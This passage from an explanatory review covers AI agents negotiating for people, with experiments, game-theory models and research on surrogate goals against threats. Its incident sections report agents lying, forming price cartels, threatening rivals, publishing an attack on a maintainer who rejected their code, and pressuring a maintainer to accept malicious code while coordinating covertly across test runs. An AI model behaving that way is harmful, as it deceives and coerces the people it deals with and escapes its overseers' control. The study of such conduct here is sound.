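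On average, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item, a sizeable difference given that the median price across all four markets was $12. One buyer paid an Opus agent $65 for a broken folding bike and paid a Haiku agent $38 for the same bike. As a buyer, Opus paid about $2.45 less than Haiku.

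Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, what it sold for, or what a buyer paid. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because participants chose their own instructions. Aggressive sellers received roughly $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the difference largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The adjustment is right if the higher asking prices reflected better goods, but if they were a way of bargaining hard, it removes part of the effect being measured.

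People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, hardly noticed their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 while those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

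Before the survey, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets, though not which model had produced them. This was more than a customer would normally know. In an ordinary market, a seller who wanted at least $30 for a bike and received $38 would see a good deal and never learn that it could have sold for $65. Some participants may also reasonably have cared more about getting the right item than about saving three dollars.

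### Trading books under two instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their tastes, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions.

Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes an experiment with 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone left with a book. On a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless agents did 0.02 better than cooperative ones, while agents running on Opus did 0.12 better than those running on Haiku, a difference six times as large.

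Agents instructed to be cooperative accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as those instructed to be ruthless but lost very little by doing so. An agent that concedes more often is therefore not necessarily a worse representative. The loss may have been small because a book near the top of a person's list is almost as good as the one just above it, so a small sacrifice can complete a trade that would otherwise fail.

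The scores also measured success by the ranking of books that Claude inferred from the chat, rather than by the person's own ranking. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If an agent made 100 trades, each for a book it ranked higher, and the 61% applied to every trade, its owner would regret 39 of them. Agreement may be higher for books far apart in the ranking, but a stronger negotiator can still pursue the wrong book more effectively. Anthropic found that the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and to a lesser extent because of how they traded.

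Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, notes that the researchers compared the agents with human brokers, who must pass licensing exams, and suggested that AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Unlike better bargaining skills, such a test would address the 61% directly.

### How much an instruction determines

The two market experiments suggest that a narrow instruction does not by itself determine how an agent behaves. Models with the same instruction bargained differently, and changing the instruction from cooperative to ruthless did not change the results much. The codebase trials support this. Each model received the same three tasks, but the older ones usually fought to the end or forced a result, while Mythos 5 nearly always agreed a truce.

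Behaviour that might look like a consequence of an agent's objective can also depend on its training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When the company left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. The incentive to earn money in the simulation could not explain the difference, because it applied with or without that training.

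Instructions can still matter. Project Swap compared the gap between a large and a small model with the gap between two particular prompts. More extreme prompts might have produced a wider gap, as the ruthless "Art of the Deal" agent in the MIT competition suggests. If every buyer and seller used the same model, none of them would have an advantage from it, and instructions would account for more of any remaining differences.

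A market where colleagues swap books is also a limited test of hard bargaining. Anthropic's employees had volunteered, the stakes were low, and all the agents were versions of Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that its first market was not especially competitive or adversarial. Agents for two companies in a dispute over a large contract might have more to threaten each other with.

### Negotiators already in use

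Walmart has used software from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers too small to justify a buyer's time. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in Canada in which the software negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached a deal with 64% of them, in an average of 11 days. The deals saved Walmart 1.5% and gave it longer to pay. These are company figures, and Walmart managers co-wrote the article.

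The pilot shows that many suppliers will settle with a machine, but not that the machine bargains better than a person. Walmart's buyers had not been negotiating individually with most of these suppliers, so the natural comparison is with standard terms. The 36% without a deal are also hard to interpret, because a supplier that rejects new payment terms can probably carry on under its existing contract. That makes an impasse much less harmful than a failed joint order. Data on the suppliers' profits would help to show whether the deals created value or only moved it to Walmart, but few independent studies have such data.

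Clubic reports that personal agents in the United States now negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments, and that the most capable agents often require a paid subscription. Given the results of Project Deal, customers with cheaper agents may get worse terms without realising it. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, sees an opportunity for people who could never afford a negotiator, but warns that bargaining power could become more unequal if the wealthiest people get the best agents first.

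Developers are still working out what such an agent owes the other side. According to a *Financial Times* report that Colliander summarises, Anthropic has consulted law firms about how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It has also considered how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and whether the user should sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment. Unlike an instruction to get the best price, a signed document could specify when the agent should stop as well as what it should try to win.

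### Escalation without a strategy

Some automated systems escalate without modelling an opponent. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. He recorded their prices and explained them in the blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, just low enough to be the cheapest. The other then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller did not have the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if somebody ordered one, which would explain why it always charged more. Each day, both prices therefore grew by a factor of:

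0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price rose by nearly 27% a day, from $2.2 million to $23.7 million in ten days. Starting from $100, the same two rules would take about 52 days to reach that price. The day after the peak, the cheaper seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. The other seller's program, still applying the same multiplier, cut its price to $134.97.

Each rule was reasonable on its own, since sellers often undercut a competitor slightly or add a margin to a supplier's price. Whether prices rose or fell depended on the product of the two multipliers, which the sellers had set separately. If the second multiplier had been 1.001, the product would have been just below 1 and prices would have drifted down. The case shows that an observer cannot infer threats, hostility or even self-interest from escalation alone. The escalation was also harmless,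 since the sellers lost little more than a possible sale.

More capable agents can escalate in a similar way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Crowding in the queue gave each agent a reason to send requests more often, which made the crowding worse.

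Language models can also raise prices deliberately. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a simulated market, gave them the same wholesale cost and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used public listings to match one another's prices to the penny. The simpler pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied took far longer to reach high prices. A regulator who saw only the prices might struggle to distinguish an agreement from two badly matched pricing rules, although the remedies would differ.

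### Pressure on people

Few public records show a deployed agent pressuring someone to get its way. One is *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Shambaugh writes that an AI agent submitted a change to the project's code in February, and that he rejected it because the project wanted a human contributor. The agent then researched him, published a post that attacked his character and accused him of prejudice, and later apologised.

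The post was strictly a punishment rather than a threat, because the agent had not first demanded that Shambaugh accept the change. It might still have put pressure on him or on other volunteers who expected the same treatment. An anonymous person who later claimed to run the agent denied ordering the attack. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the agent had chosen the tactic itself, followed a general instruction to stand its ground, or received help from its operator.

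In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed a second case, in which Mythos 5 pressured the real maintainer of an open-source project during a cybersecurity test. Anderson reports that the agent was trying to get the maintainer to accept malicious code, and that copies of the model had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Because the test supplied the goal, the case is better evidence of what the model could and would do under those conditions than of how it behaves in ordinary work.

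Incidents like these show that this behaviour can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often. People report an agent that attacks them by name but have no reason to report one that accepts a refusal, and nobody counts all the encounters. Anthropic reran its book markets with a different instruction or model, but investigators cannot do that with these incidents. Even a complete log of what the agent wrote and did would not show whether a broader objective would have stopped it.

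## What changes when the objective counts others or has several parts

A designer who doesn't want an agent to fight over the loading dock can change what the agent maximises. The new objective might give some weight to the other side's payoff or score each outcome on several measures instead of one.

### Giving weight to the other side's payoff

An agent with an other-regarding weight λ maximises:

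own payoff + λ × the other side's payoff

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at λ = 1 it maximises the two sides' total. An agent with λ = 1/3 will give up 1 only if the other side gains more than 3.

Suppose that both agents in the loading-dock game have the same weight λ. Yielding together is then worth 3 + 3λ to each agent, insisting alone is worth 5, yielding to an agent that insists is worth 5λ, and a collision is worth −4 − 4λ. If p is the probability that the other agent insists, an agent is willing to randomise only when:

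(3 + 3λ)(1 − p) + 5λp = 5(1 − p) − (4 + 4λ)p

Solving for p gives:

p = (2 − 3λ) / (6(1 + λ))

| λ | Chance that each agent insists | Collisions | Average gain per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 2.78 |
| 2/3 | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |

A modest weight therefore prevents most collisions. But when the weight is below 2/3, the game still has equilibria in which one agent always insists and the other always yields, and the weight does not determine which agent gets the better role.

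A negative weight makes an agent spiteful. At λ = −1/3, each agent insists 75% of the time and they collide in 56% of plays. In the Diplomacy experiments by Kramár and colleagues, the sanctioning agents put a weight of −1 on any player that broke an agreement, which made them willing to accept losses to punish that player. Such a weight is risky if the agent can mistake an accident for a betrayal.

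Caring about the other side also makes threats less attractive. By threatening to withhold delivery data, A can raise its share of the rebate from 5 to 7, but carrying out the threat costs A 1 and B 5. A gains on average by threatening only if the probability that B refuses is below:

(1 − λ) / (4(1 + λ))

This limit is one in four for a selfish agent and one in eight at λ = 1/3. At λ = 1 it is zero, because the threat can only move money between the companies or destroy it.

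### The cost of being the only agent that cares

An agent with λ above 2/3 yields regardless of what it expects the other agent to do. A selfish opponent that predicts this will insist, taking 5 and leaving the first agent 0. The companies then gain 5 in total instead of the 6 they would get if both agents yielded. The first agent cannot recover the missing 1 alone, because insisting would only cause a collision.

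The same thing happens when the agents divide the rebate of 10. A breakdown costs a caring agent more, because it regrets the other side's loss as well as its own. If A has λ = 1/3 and B is selfish, Nash's formula maximises:

(x + (10 − x)/3)(10 − x)

The maximum is at x = 2.5, so A's company gets 2.5 and B's gets 7.5. At λ = 1/2, A's company gets nothing.

Companies choosing their agents' objectives face a prisoner's dilemma. In the loading-dock game, two caring agents (λ above 2/3) earn their companies 3 each, and two selfish agents playing the mixed equilibrium earn 2 each. If only one agent cares, its company gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each company therefore does better with a selfish agent whatever the other sends, although both would prefer two caring agents to two selfish ones.

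The language models that Piche and colleagues trained showed the same pattern in Trust-and-Split, a coin-dividing game. Against a partner that maximised the two sides' total, a greedy agent averaged only 0.7 points more than a caring one, an advantage that a small fine or the loss of some future business would have outweighed. The advantage grew to 10 points against a greedy partner, which is harder to offset and gives a company a stronger reason not to be the first to send a caring agent.

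An agent that counts others' outcomes may lose less by doing so when the stakes are low. In Anthropic's book markets, cooperative agents did almost as well as ruthless ones, although telling an agent to cooperate does not set a known weight λ on others' outcomes.

An agent that cares about the other side's payoff also has to know that payoff. With λ = 1/2, A would give up an item worth 4 to it if it believed the item was worth more than 8 to B. A selfish B could therefore claim that an item it barely wants is worth 9 to it, so that A gives it up. The two payoffs also need a common unit. If B's designer measures the same outcomes in points half as large, B's numbers double, and so does B's influence on A's choice. Nash's solution avoids this problem because it does not depend on the units.

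### Early experiments with prosocial agents

Most experiments that build such a weight into an agent's reward are several years old and used small neural networks. In one of them, *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues had pairs of agents divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Neither agent knew how much the other valued each item, and both got nothing without a deal. Selfish agents learned from their own reward, while prosocial agents learned from the pair's total, which corresponds to λ = 1.

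Some pairs could send each other strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and did not bind the sender. Economists call such messages cheap talk. The table shows the share of the largest possible total that the pairs achieved:

| Pair | No communication | Cheap talk only |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 75% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% |

The prosocial pairs developed a working code for communicating. A separate program that read their messages could identify 81% of the second agent's item values, compared with 20% for a baseline that had no information about the game. For selfish pairs, it could identify only 25%, and their messages mostly repeated one symbol. Theory predicts this result, because an agent has no reason to share information that the other agent will use against it.

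Prosocial pairs still achieved 95% without any communication, so most of the difference came from the objective rather than the talk. Selfish agents also did better when they could exchange proposals that bound the sender, and they reached 87% with both proposals and cheap talk.

Cao and colleagues then trained a selfish agent in a community of ten agents, either one or five of them prosocial. The selfish agent took between 76% and 100% of everything it valued when bargaining with the prosocial agents, and at least 95% when it could recognise each partner. Being known as considerate can therefore make an agent easier to exploit.

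An agent that cares about others can still help its own principal if the other side's best response to cooperation is to cooperate. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) studied a game in which two hunters choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting yields a high reward only if both do it, and foraging is safe.

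Suppose two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter loses 3. A selfish agent will hunt only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to join. For an agent with λ = 1, the threshold is 40%, because it also counts the loss its partner would suffer by hunting alone. The caring agent therefore hunts more readily, its partner learns that hunting is safe, and both earn more.

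In the two-player version, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. But when five agents were all connected to one another, a single prosocial agent had little influence. In another five-player game, the result depended on whichever player made the least effort, and coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in a social dilemma, where a selfish partner gains by defecting against a cooperator. The loading-dock game has this feature too.

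### Agents that dislike unequal results

Some designers have tried to make agents care about fairness without leaving them defenceless. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model that economists use to explain human behaviour. For two agents, it is:

own payoff − α × (amount by which the agent is behind) − β × (amount by which it is ahead)

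The researchers loosely compare α to envy and β to guilt. In the loading-dock game, guilt reduces the value of insisting alone from 5 to 5 − 5β, so an agent with β above 0.4 prefers to yield together. Envy reduces the value of yielding to an insistent agent from 0 to −5α. An agent with α above 0.8 would rather collide than yield, because a collision leaves both sides equally badly off.

An agent with β = 0.5 and α = 1 therefore does best by matching the other's move. Two such agents can settle on yielding, which earns 3 each, or get stuck in collisions. Against a selfish opponent, the only equilibrium is mixed, with each agent insisting one time in three. Both companies then average 2. The selfish side can no longer take 5 every time, but the agents collide in 11% of plays, as often as two selfish agents would.

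Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt separately in groups of five learning agents. In Cleanup, the agents collected apples that grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In groups of guilty agents, two members regularly cleaned the water, which kept the apples growing. In Harvest, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many in one place. Any agent could give up 1 point to deduct 50 from another, and a single envious agent was enough to stop the overharvesting.

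Both solutions had drawbacks. The fines in Harvest destroyed much of what the group had gained. Guilt worked in Cleanup only when most of the group shared it, because others could easily exploit guilty agents. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because fining an agent for staying in the orchard does not teach it to clean.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a group does better if its members have different preferences. They gave each agent a target for how rewards should be distributed, expressed as an angle. At 0° it wanted rewards only for itself, at 45° it wanted its own reward to equal the others' average, and at 90° it wanted rewards only for others. Each agent's objective was its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target. The table shows the groups' average total rewards in Cleanup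 and in a variant of Harvest:

| Population | Harvest variant | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Agents whose objective was equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup. One likely reason is that this objective depends only on the ratio of rewards, so a group where everyone earns equally little satisfies it as well as one where everyone earns equally a lot. The two groups would score very differently under the objective of an agent with λ = 1.

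The mixed population at 75° did best in Cleanup, but McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so this does not show that the mixture was the cause. At 45°, where the table allows a direct comparison, mixing made little difference. The uniformly altruistic groups earned a lot in total, but a few members received most of it. A group can therefore earn a high total and still divide it in a way that some of the agents' principals would reject.

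### Changing the score of a war game

A designer who controls the rules can leave each agent selfish but change what it earns. In ordinary Diplomacy, players capture supply centres, and when one player wins, the others lose. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach et al., 2023) introduced a version in which a player earns points each year equal to its supply centres minus its military units. A player with six centres earns 4 points if it has two units and none if it has six. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries only to maximise its own points.

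This makes disarmament profitable but also tempting to exploit. A proof for a simplified version with at least six players shows that there are equilibria in which everyone disarms, and that all players are better off the earlier they do so. The players keep the peace by jointly seizing the centres of anyone who rearms. The proof fails if they all disarm two years before the end, because a player could then rearm and capture undefended centres before the others had time to respond. A deadline weakens the threat of retaliation here for the same reason as in Payne's nuclear crisis game.

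Mukobi and colleagues had language models play the full game, using GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and others that are now several generations old. The models captured fewer centres from one another than in ordinary Diplomacy, and most kinds of agent achieved high welfare by disarming together. But they were highly exploitable when the researchers added players designed to take advantage of them. As for an agent with a high λ, peaceful behaviour among similar players did not mean that they could protect themselves.

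Captures also fell partly because players had fewer units to attack with. The result is still useful evidence about objectives, because the new score made the models fight less without any instruction to value the other players' points. Payne's agents, by contrast, played a game in which one side could gain territory only if the other lost it.

### When two fair-minded agents disagree about fairness

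Even if both sides want a cooperative result, they may want different ones. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a variant of a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. A's payoff comes first:

| | B chooses Bach | B chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
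| A chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that wants the largest total will choose Bach, which gives 5 instead of 4. An agent that wants to help the worse-off side will choose Stravinsky, which gives that side 2 instead of 1. If they toss a coin and both follow it, they average 3 and 1.5. Under Nash's standard, the coin toss is best because the product of those averages, 4.5, is the largest possible. All three standards treat the two sides impartially, but if A maximises the total while B helps the worse-off side, both get nothing.

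The problem does not arise when the two sides are in identical positions. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial standard. The problem also did not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate. LOLA agents, which use opponent shaping, cooperated there even with partners they had not trained with. In the concert game, agents from separate training runs learned to choose different concerts and often failed to coordinate with each other.

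Stastny and colleagues also tested agents that each had an explicit standard of fairness and punished any partner that seemed to depart from it. These agents played a game in which two players collected coins on a grid. The players could collect a shared coin only by stepping on it together, which produced the largest total payoff but benefited one of them more. The other could make the result more equal by sometimes taking a coin of its own.

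A score of 0 meant a failure to cooperate, and 1 meant the best possible result by one of the standards. Agents with the same standard scored 0.82 if their objective was the largest total and 0.95 if it penalised inequality. Agents with different standards scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which role. Different standards are therefore not always harmful, but they did harm when an agent treated its partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it.

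The proposed remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different standard. If so, the agent picks again at random from its set until the two match. It punishes only behaviour that no recognised standard would explain. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when one agent could adapt and to 0.91 when the other could.

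But an adaptable agent gives its partner a reason to be stubborn. In the concert game, let each agent accept either one standard or both, and assume that two flexible agents end up at each concert half the time:

| | B accepts only the more equal result | B accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts only the largest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| A accepts either | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A and B each do better by being stubborn if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other is stubborn. This is another game of chicken, in which the agents insist on principles instead of prices. Stastny and colleagues proved that the trade-off is general. Any agent that does better than a certain limit against partners with other standards can be exploited.

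Flexibility is still better for both sides than a deadlock. When B is stubborn, a flexible A gets 2 instead of 0. But the remedy needs a lot of information. The agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers had listed the possible standards in advance. Two companies that hide their costs from each other could find it much harder to tell an unfamiliar idea of fairness from ordinary greed.

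### Agents with several measures

A company may care about delivery dates and legal risk as well as price. A multi-objective agent scores each outcome on each measure and keeps the scores separate until it has to choose. The list of scores is called a payoff vector. For example, (5, 3) might mean that a deal saves 5 thousand euros and the goods arrive 3 days early.

The agent then needs a rule for comparing vectors, and different rules can lead to different choices. Say that A can choose among (7, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 5):

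- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of one-half, the three offers score 3.5, 4 and 3.5, so the agent takes the second.
- A threshold sets a minimum on one measure. If the goods must arrive at least 4 days early, the agent takes the third offer.
- A priority order compares the most important measure first and uses the others only to break ties. If money comes first, the agent takes the first offer, and it would do so even if the second saved only one euro less.

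A weighted sum turns the vector back into a single number, so all of game theory's predictions for an ordinary payoff maximiser still apply. The extra measure changes only the payoffs, and sometimes that change makes no difference to a threat.

In the dispute over delivery data, suppose both agents also value the companies' partnership at 4, and withholding the data would end it. If A carried out the threat, A would then lose 5 and B would lose 9. The difference is still 4, so Nash's formula still gives A 7 of the 10. Valuing the partnership restrains A only if A values it more than B does, or if B might refuse. A now gains by threatening only if the chance of refusal is below one in six, down from one in four.

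Thresholds and priority orders can change an agent's behaviour more sharply. If A's company rules out any action that would leave B worse off by more than 2, A can no longer threaten to withhold the data. But a threshold on the agent's own share, such as a minimum of 7, is the kind of commitment that leads to deadlock. An agent that puts avoiding collisions above everything else will yield if it sees any chance that the other agent will insist. Such an agent is as easy for a selfish opponent to exploit as one with a high λ.

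### Trading one issue for another

When a negotiation covers several issues, each side can give up what it values less. One of the prosocial pairs that Cao and colleagues trained had four peppers, five cherries and one strawberry to divide:

| | Pepper | Cherry | Strawberry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first agent | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Value to the second agent | 7 | 0 | 10 |

The agents divided the items so that the first got all the cherries and the second got everything else, for payoffs of 35 and 38, the highest possible total. An even split of every kind of item would have given them 24 and 19. They could not gain in this way if they were dividing only money, because a euro is worth the same to both.

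Each agent here had a single payoff, the total value of its items, so these gains do not require a multi-objective agent. They depend on the deal having several parts and on the agent's objective including them. If the first agent's payoff had counted only peppers, it would have fought for four items worth 4 points to its principal and given away cherries worth 35. A narrow objective can therefore create a conflict that the principals do not have.

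More issues also give the agents more to argue about and more possible deals to search. Two agents could agree to trade the cherries for the peppers and still deadlock over the strawberry, which they value about equally.

### A game without an equilibrium

Several measures can also make behaviour harder to predict. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, give an example in which both agents always receive the same vector. One agent chooses i and the other chooses j, each from 0, 1 and 2, and both receive (4 − i − j, i + j):

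| | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| i = 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| i = 2 | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Both agents receive the same two scores, which always add up to 4. The first agent's utility is the sum of the squares of the scores, so it prefers them to be unequal. The second agent's utility is their product, so it prefers them to be equal. At (2, 2), the first agent's utility is 8 and the second's is 4. At (4, 0), they are 16 and 0. The agents' interests are completely opposed, because the first agent's utility is always 16 minus twice the second's.

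If the agents play many times, we can judge the average vector, as a manager who reviews performance once a year might. If a and b are the average values of i and j, the average vector is (4 − a − b, a + b).

The second agent wants a + b to equal 2, and can achieve this for any a by setting b to 2 − a. The first agent wants a + b to be as far from 2 as possible. Whatever b is, the first agent can move the sum at least 1 away from 2 by always playing 0 or always playing 2. In an equilibrium, a + b would have to equal 2 and also differ from 2 by at least 1, so no equilibrium exists, even if the agents can randomise.

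If the agents instead apply their utility to each play and then average the results, there is an equilibrium in which the second agent always plays 1 and the first plays 0 and 2 half the time each. Every play then gives (3, 1) or (1, 3), either of which is worth 10 to the first agent and 3 to the second, and neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. These strategies are unstable when the agents apply their utility to the average payoffs, because (3, 1) and (1, 3) average to (2, 2). The first agent would prefer to play 0 every time and keep the average at (3, 1).

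Rădulescu and colleagues proved that the two ways of averaging always give the same result if the agents use weighted sums. The results can differ under other rules, such as thresholds. For example, a company can accept some late deliveries if it requires them to be on time on average, but not if it requires every delivery to be on time.

In the researchers' simulations, learning agents that judged averages kept changing their strategies. An outside signal that recommended a move to each agent could stabilise them, provided that each agent judged its average separately for every recommendation. Without an equilibrium, a company cannot rely on equilibrium analysis to predict what its agent will do. The lack of an equilibrium is not in itself a conflict, since the scores in this game add up to 4 whatever happens. Other games with the same utility functions do have equilibria when agents judge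 averages, so the problem depends on the payoffs as well as the objectives.

### What a broader objective leaves unsolved

Putting weight on the other side's payoff helps more with private information than with the other causes of breakdown that Fearon identified. In the tough-or-weak case, if A is equally likely to be tough or weak, a selfish B makes a low offer and risks a fight. If B puts weight λ on A's payoff, the low offer is worth 0.55 + 0.35λ to B, and a safe offer of 0.5 is worth 0.5 + 0.5λ. B therefore makes the safe offer once λ is above 1/3, which stops the fights, and B's principal loses only 0.05 on average.

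Giving weight to the other side's payoff does less to make promises credible. An agent with λ below 1 will avoid waste, but it still prefers a euro for itself to a euro for the other side, so it seeks the larger share of whatever there is to divide. In the two-year dispute described earlier, A would still demand everything in the second year at any λ below 1. B would refrain from attacking in the first year only if its own weight were above about 0.71, and B's principal would then get 1 in total instead of the 1.5 it could expect from fighting.

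When λ = 1 for both agents, they favour the same outcome and have no reason to lie or make threats, provided they measure payoffs in the same units. But each principal could do better by secretly replacing its agent with a selfish one. To prevent this, the principals would need a way to check each other's agents, and the instructions in a language model's prompt are weak evidence of what it will do. A mediator like the one Erdogan and colleagues tested avoids part of this difficulty, because the agents do not have to weigh each other's payoffs. But it needs to know their true values, and a selfish agent may have a reason to misstate them.

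## Surrogate goals and commitments that make threats less harmful

Giving weight to others' interests can stop an agent from threatening them, but it does not protect the agent from their threats. As a defence, Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, proposed that designers give the agent an extra goal that its principal does not care about, in the hope that others will threaten this surrogate goal instead of something the principal values. His example was a goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's post named it.

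### How a surrogate goal works

Suppose that Alice demands 3 from Bob and threatens an attack that would cost her 1 and Bob 10. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent, which pays with probability 0.7. If it refuses, Alice attacks. Bob's expected loss is:

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1

Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1, or 1.8.

Suppose that Bob changes the agent's payoff function so that it treats Alice burning 1 unit of her own money as a loss of 10, just as bad as the attack. If Alice threatens to burn the money instead of attacking, the agent faces the same payoffs as before and still pays 70% of the time. When it refuses, Alice burns her money and Bob loses nothing. Bob's expected loss falls to 2.1, and Alice still expects to gain 1.8.

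Bob loses the remaining 2.1 to extortion, which Baumann says a surrogate goal does not prevent. Bob could tell the agent never to pay. He would lose nothing if Alice believed this and gave up, but 10 if she attacked anyway. Baumann also warns that a policy that lowers threateners' gains gives them a reason to punish whoever adopts it, and that they would attack something the adopter really values. A surrogate goal that leaves Alice's prospects unchanged gives her no reason to punish him.

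The new goal should have no effect when nobody is making a threat, since Bob does not want his agent to spend his money stopping strangers from burning theirs. Baumann suggested basing the goal on something very rare, such as the sphere, or keeping it dormant until someone makes a threat. A dormant goal requires the agent to distinguish threats from ordinary offers, which Baumann considered difficult.

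### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). In their model, principals hand a game over to delegates without knowing how the delegates will play it, or even how likely each way of playing is. Before play begins, the principals can change the payoffs that the delegates pursue. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off as the original game would have, however the delegates would have played. (The model does make some mild assumptions about the delegates' play.)

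The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a broader definition. Let P be the set of strategy combinations that the agents might use, and let f be a rule that turns each combination p into a new one. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in P and every agent:

payoff under f(p) ≥ payoff under p

In the example, let q be the probability that Bob's agent pays. Bob's expected loss without the surrogate goal is 3q + 10(1 − q). If Alice threatens the surrogate goal instead, his expected loss falls to 3q, while her expected gain stays at 3q − (1 − q). Bob is therefore better off at any q below 1. This holds even if he and Alice don't know q or disagree about whether he should pay.

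A safe Pareto improvement requires less agreement than a fair-division rule. It can leave incompatible claims unchanged, such as A's and B's claims to 6.25 and 5 of the rebate, and reduce the harm done when they conflict.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes another example, simulated conflict. The two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is a rough historical precedent. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 1, A had a 60% chance of winning, and fighting would have lowered each side's payoff by 0.1. A simulation would give them expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, instead of 0.5 and 0.3 from a real war.

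The hard part is making sure both sides bargain as before. In the tough-or-weak case, a weak A accepted 0.2 because a fight would do it 0.4 of damage. If failed talks led only to a harmless simulation worth 0.6 to A, it would refuse that offer. A therefore has to commit to accepting whatever it would have accepted if the war were real, and B cannot easily check that A is keeping this commitment without knowing whether A is weak.

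### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat that cost the threatener the same amount.

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which were then corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat that the model should ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

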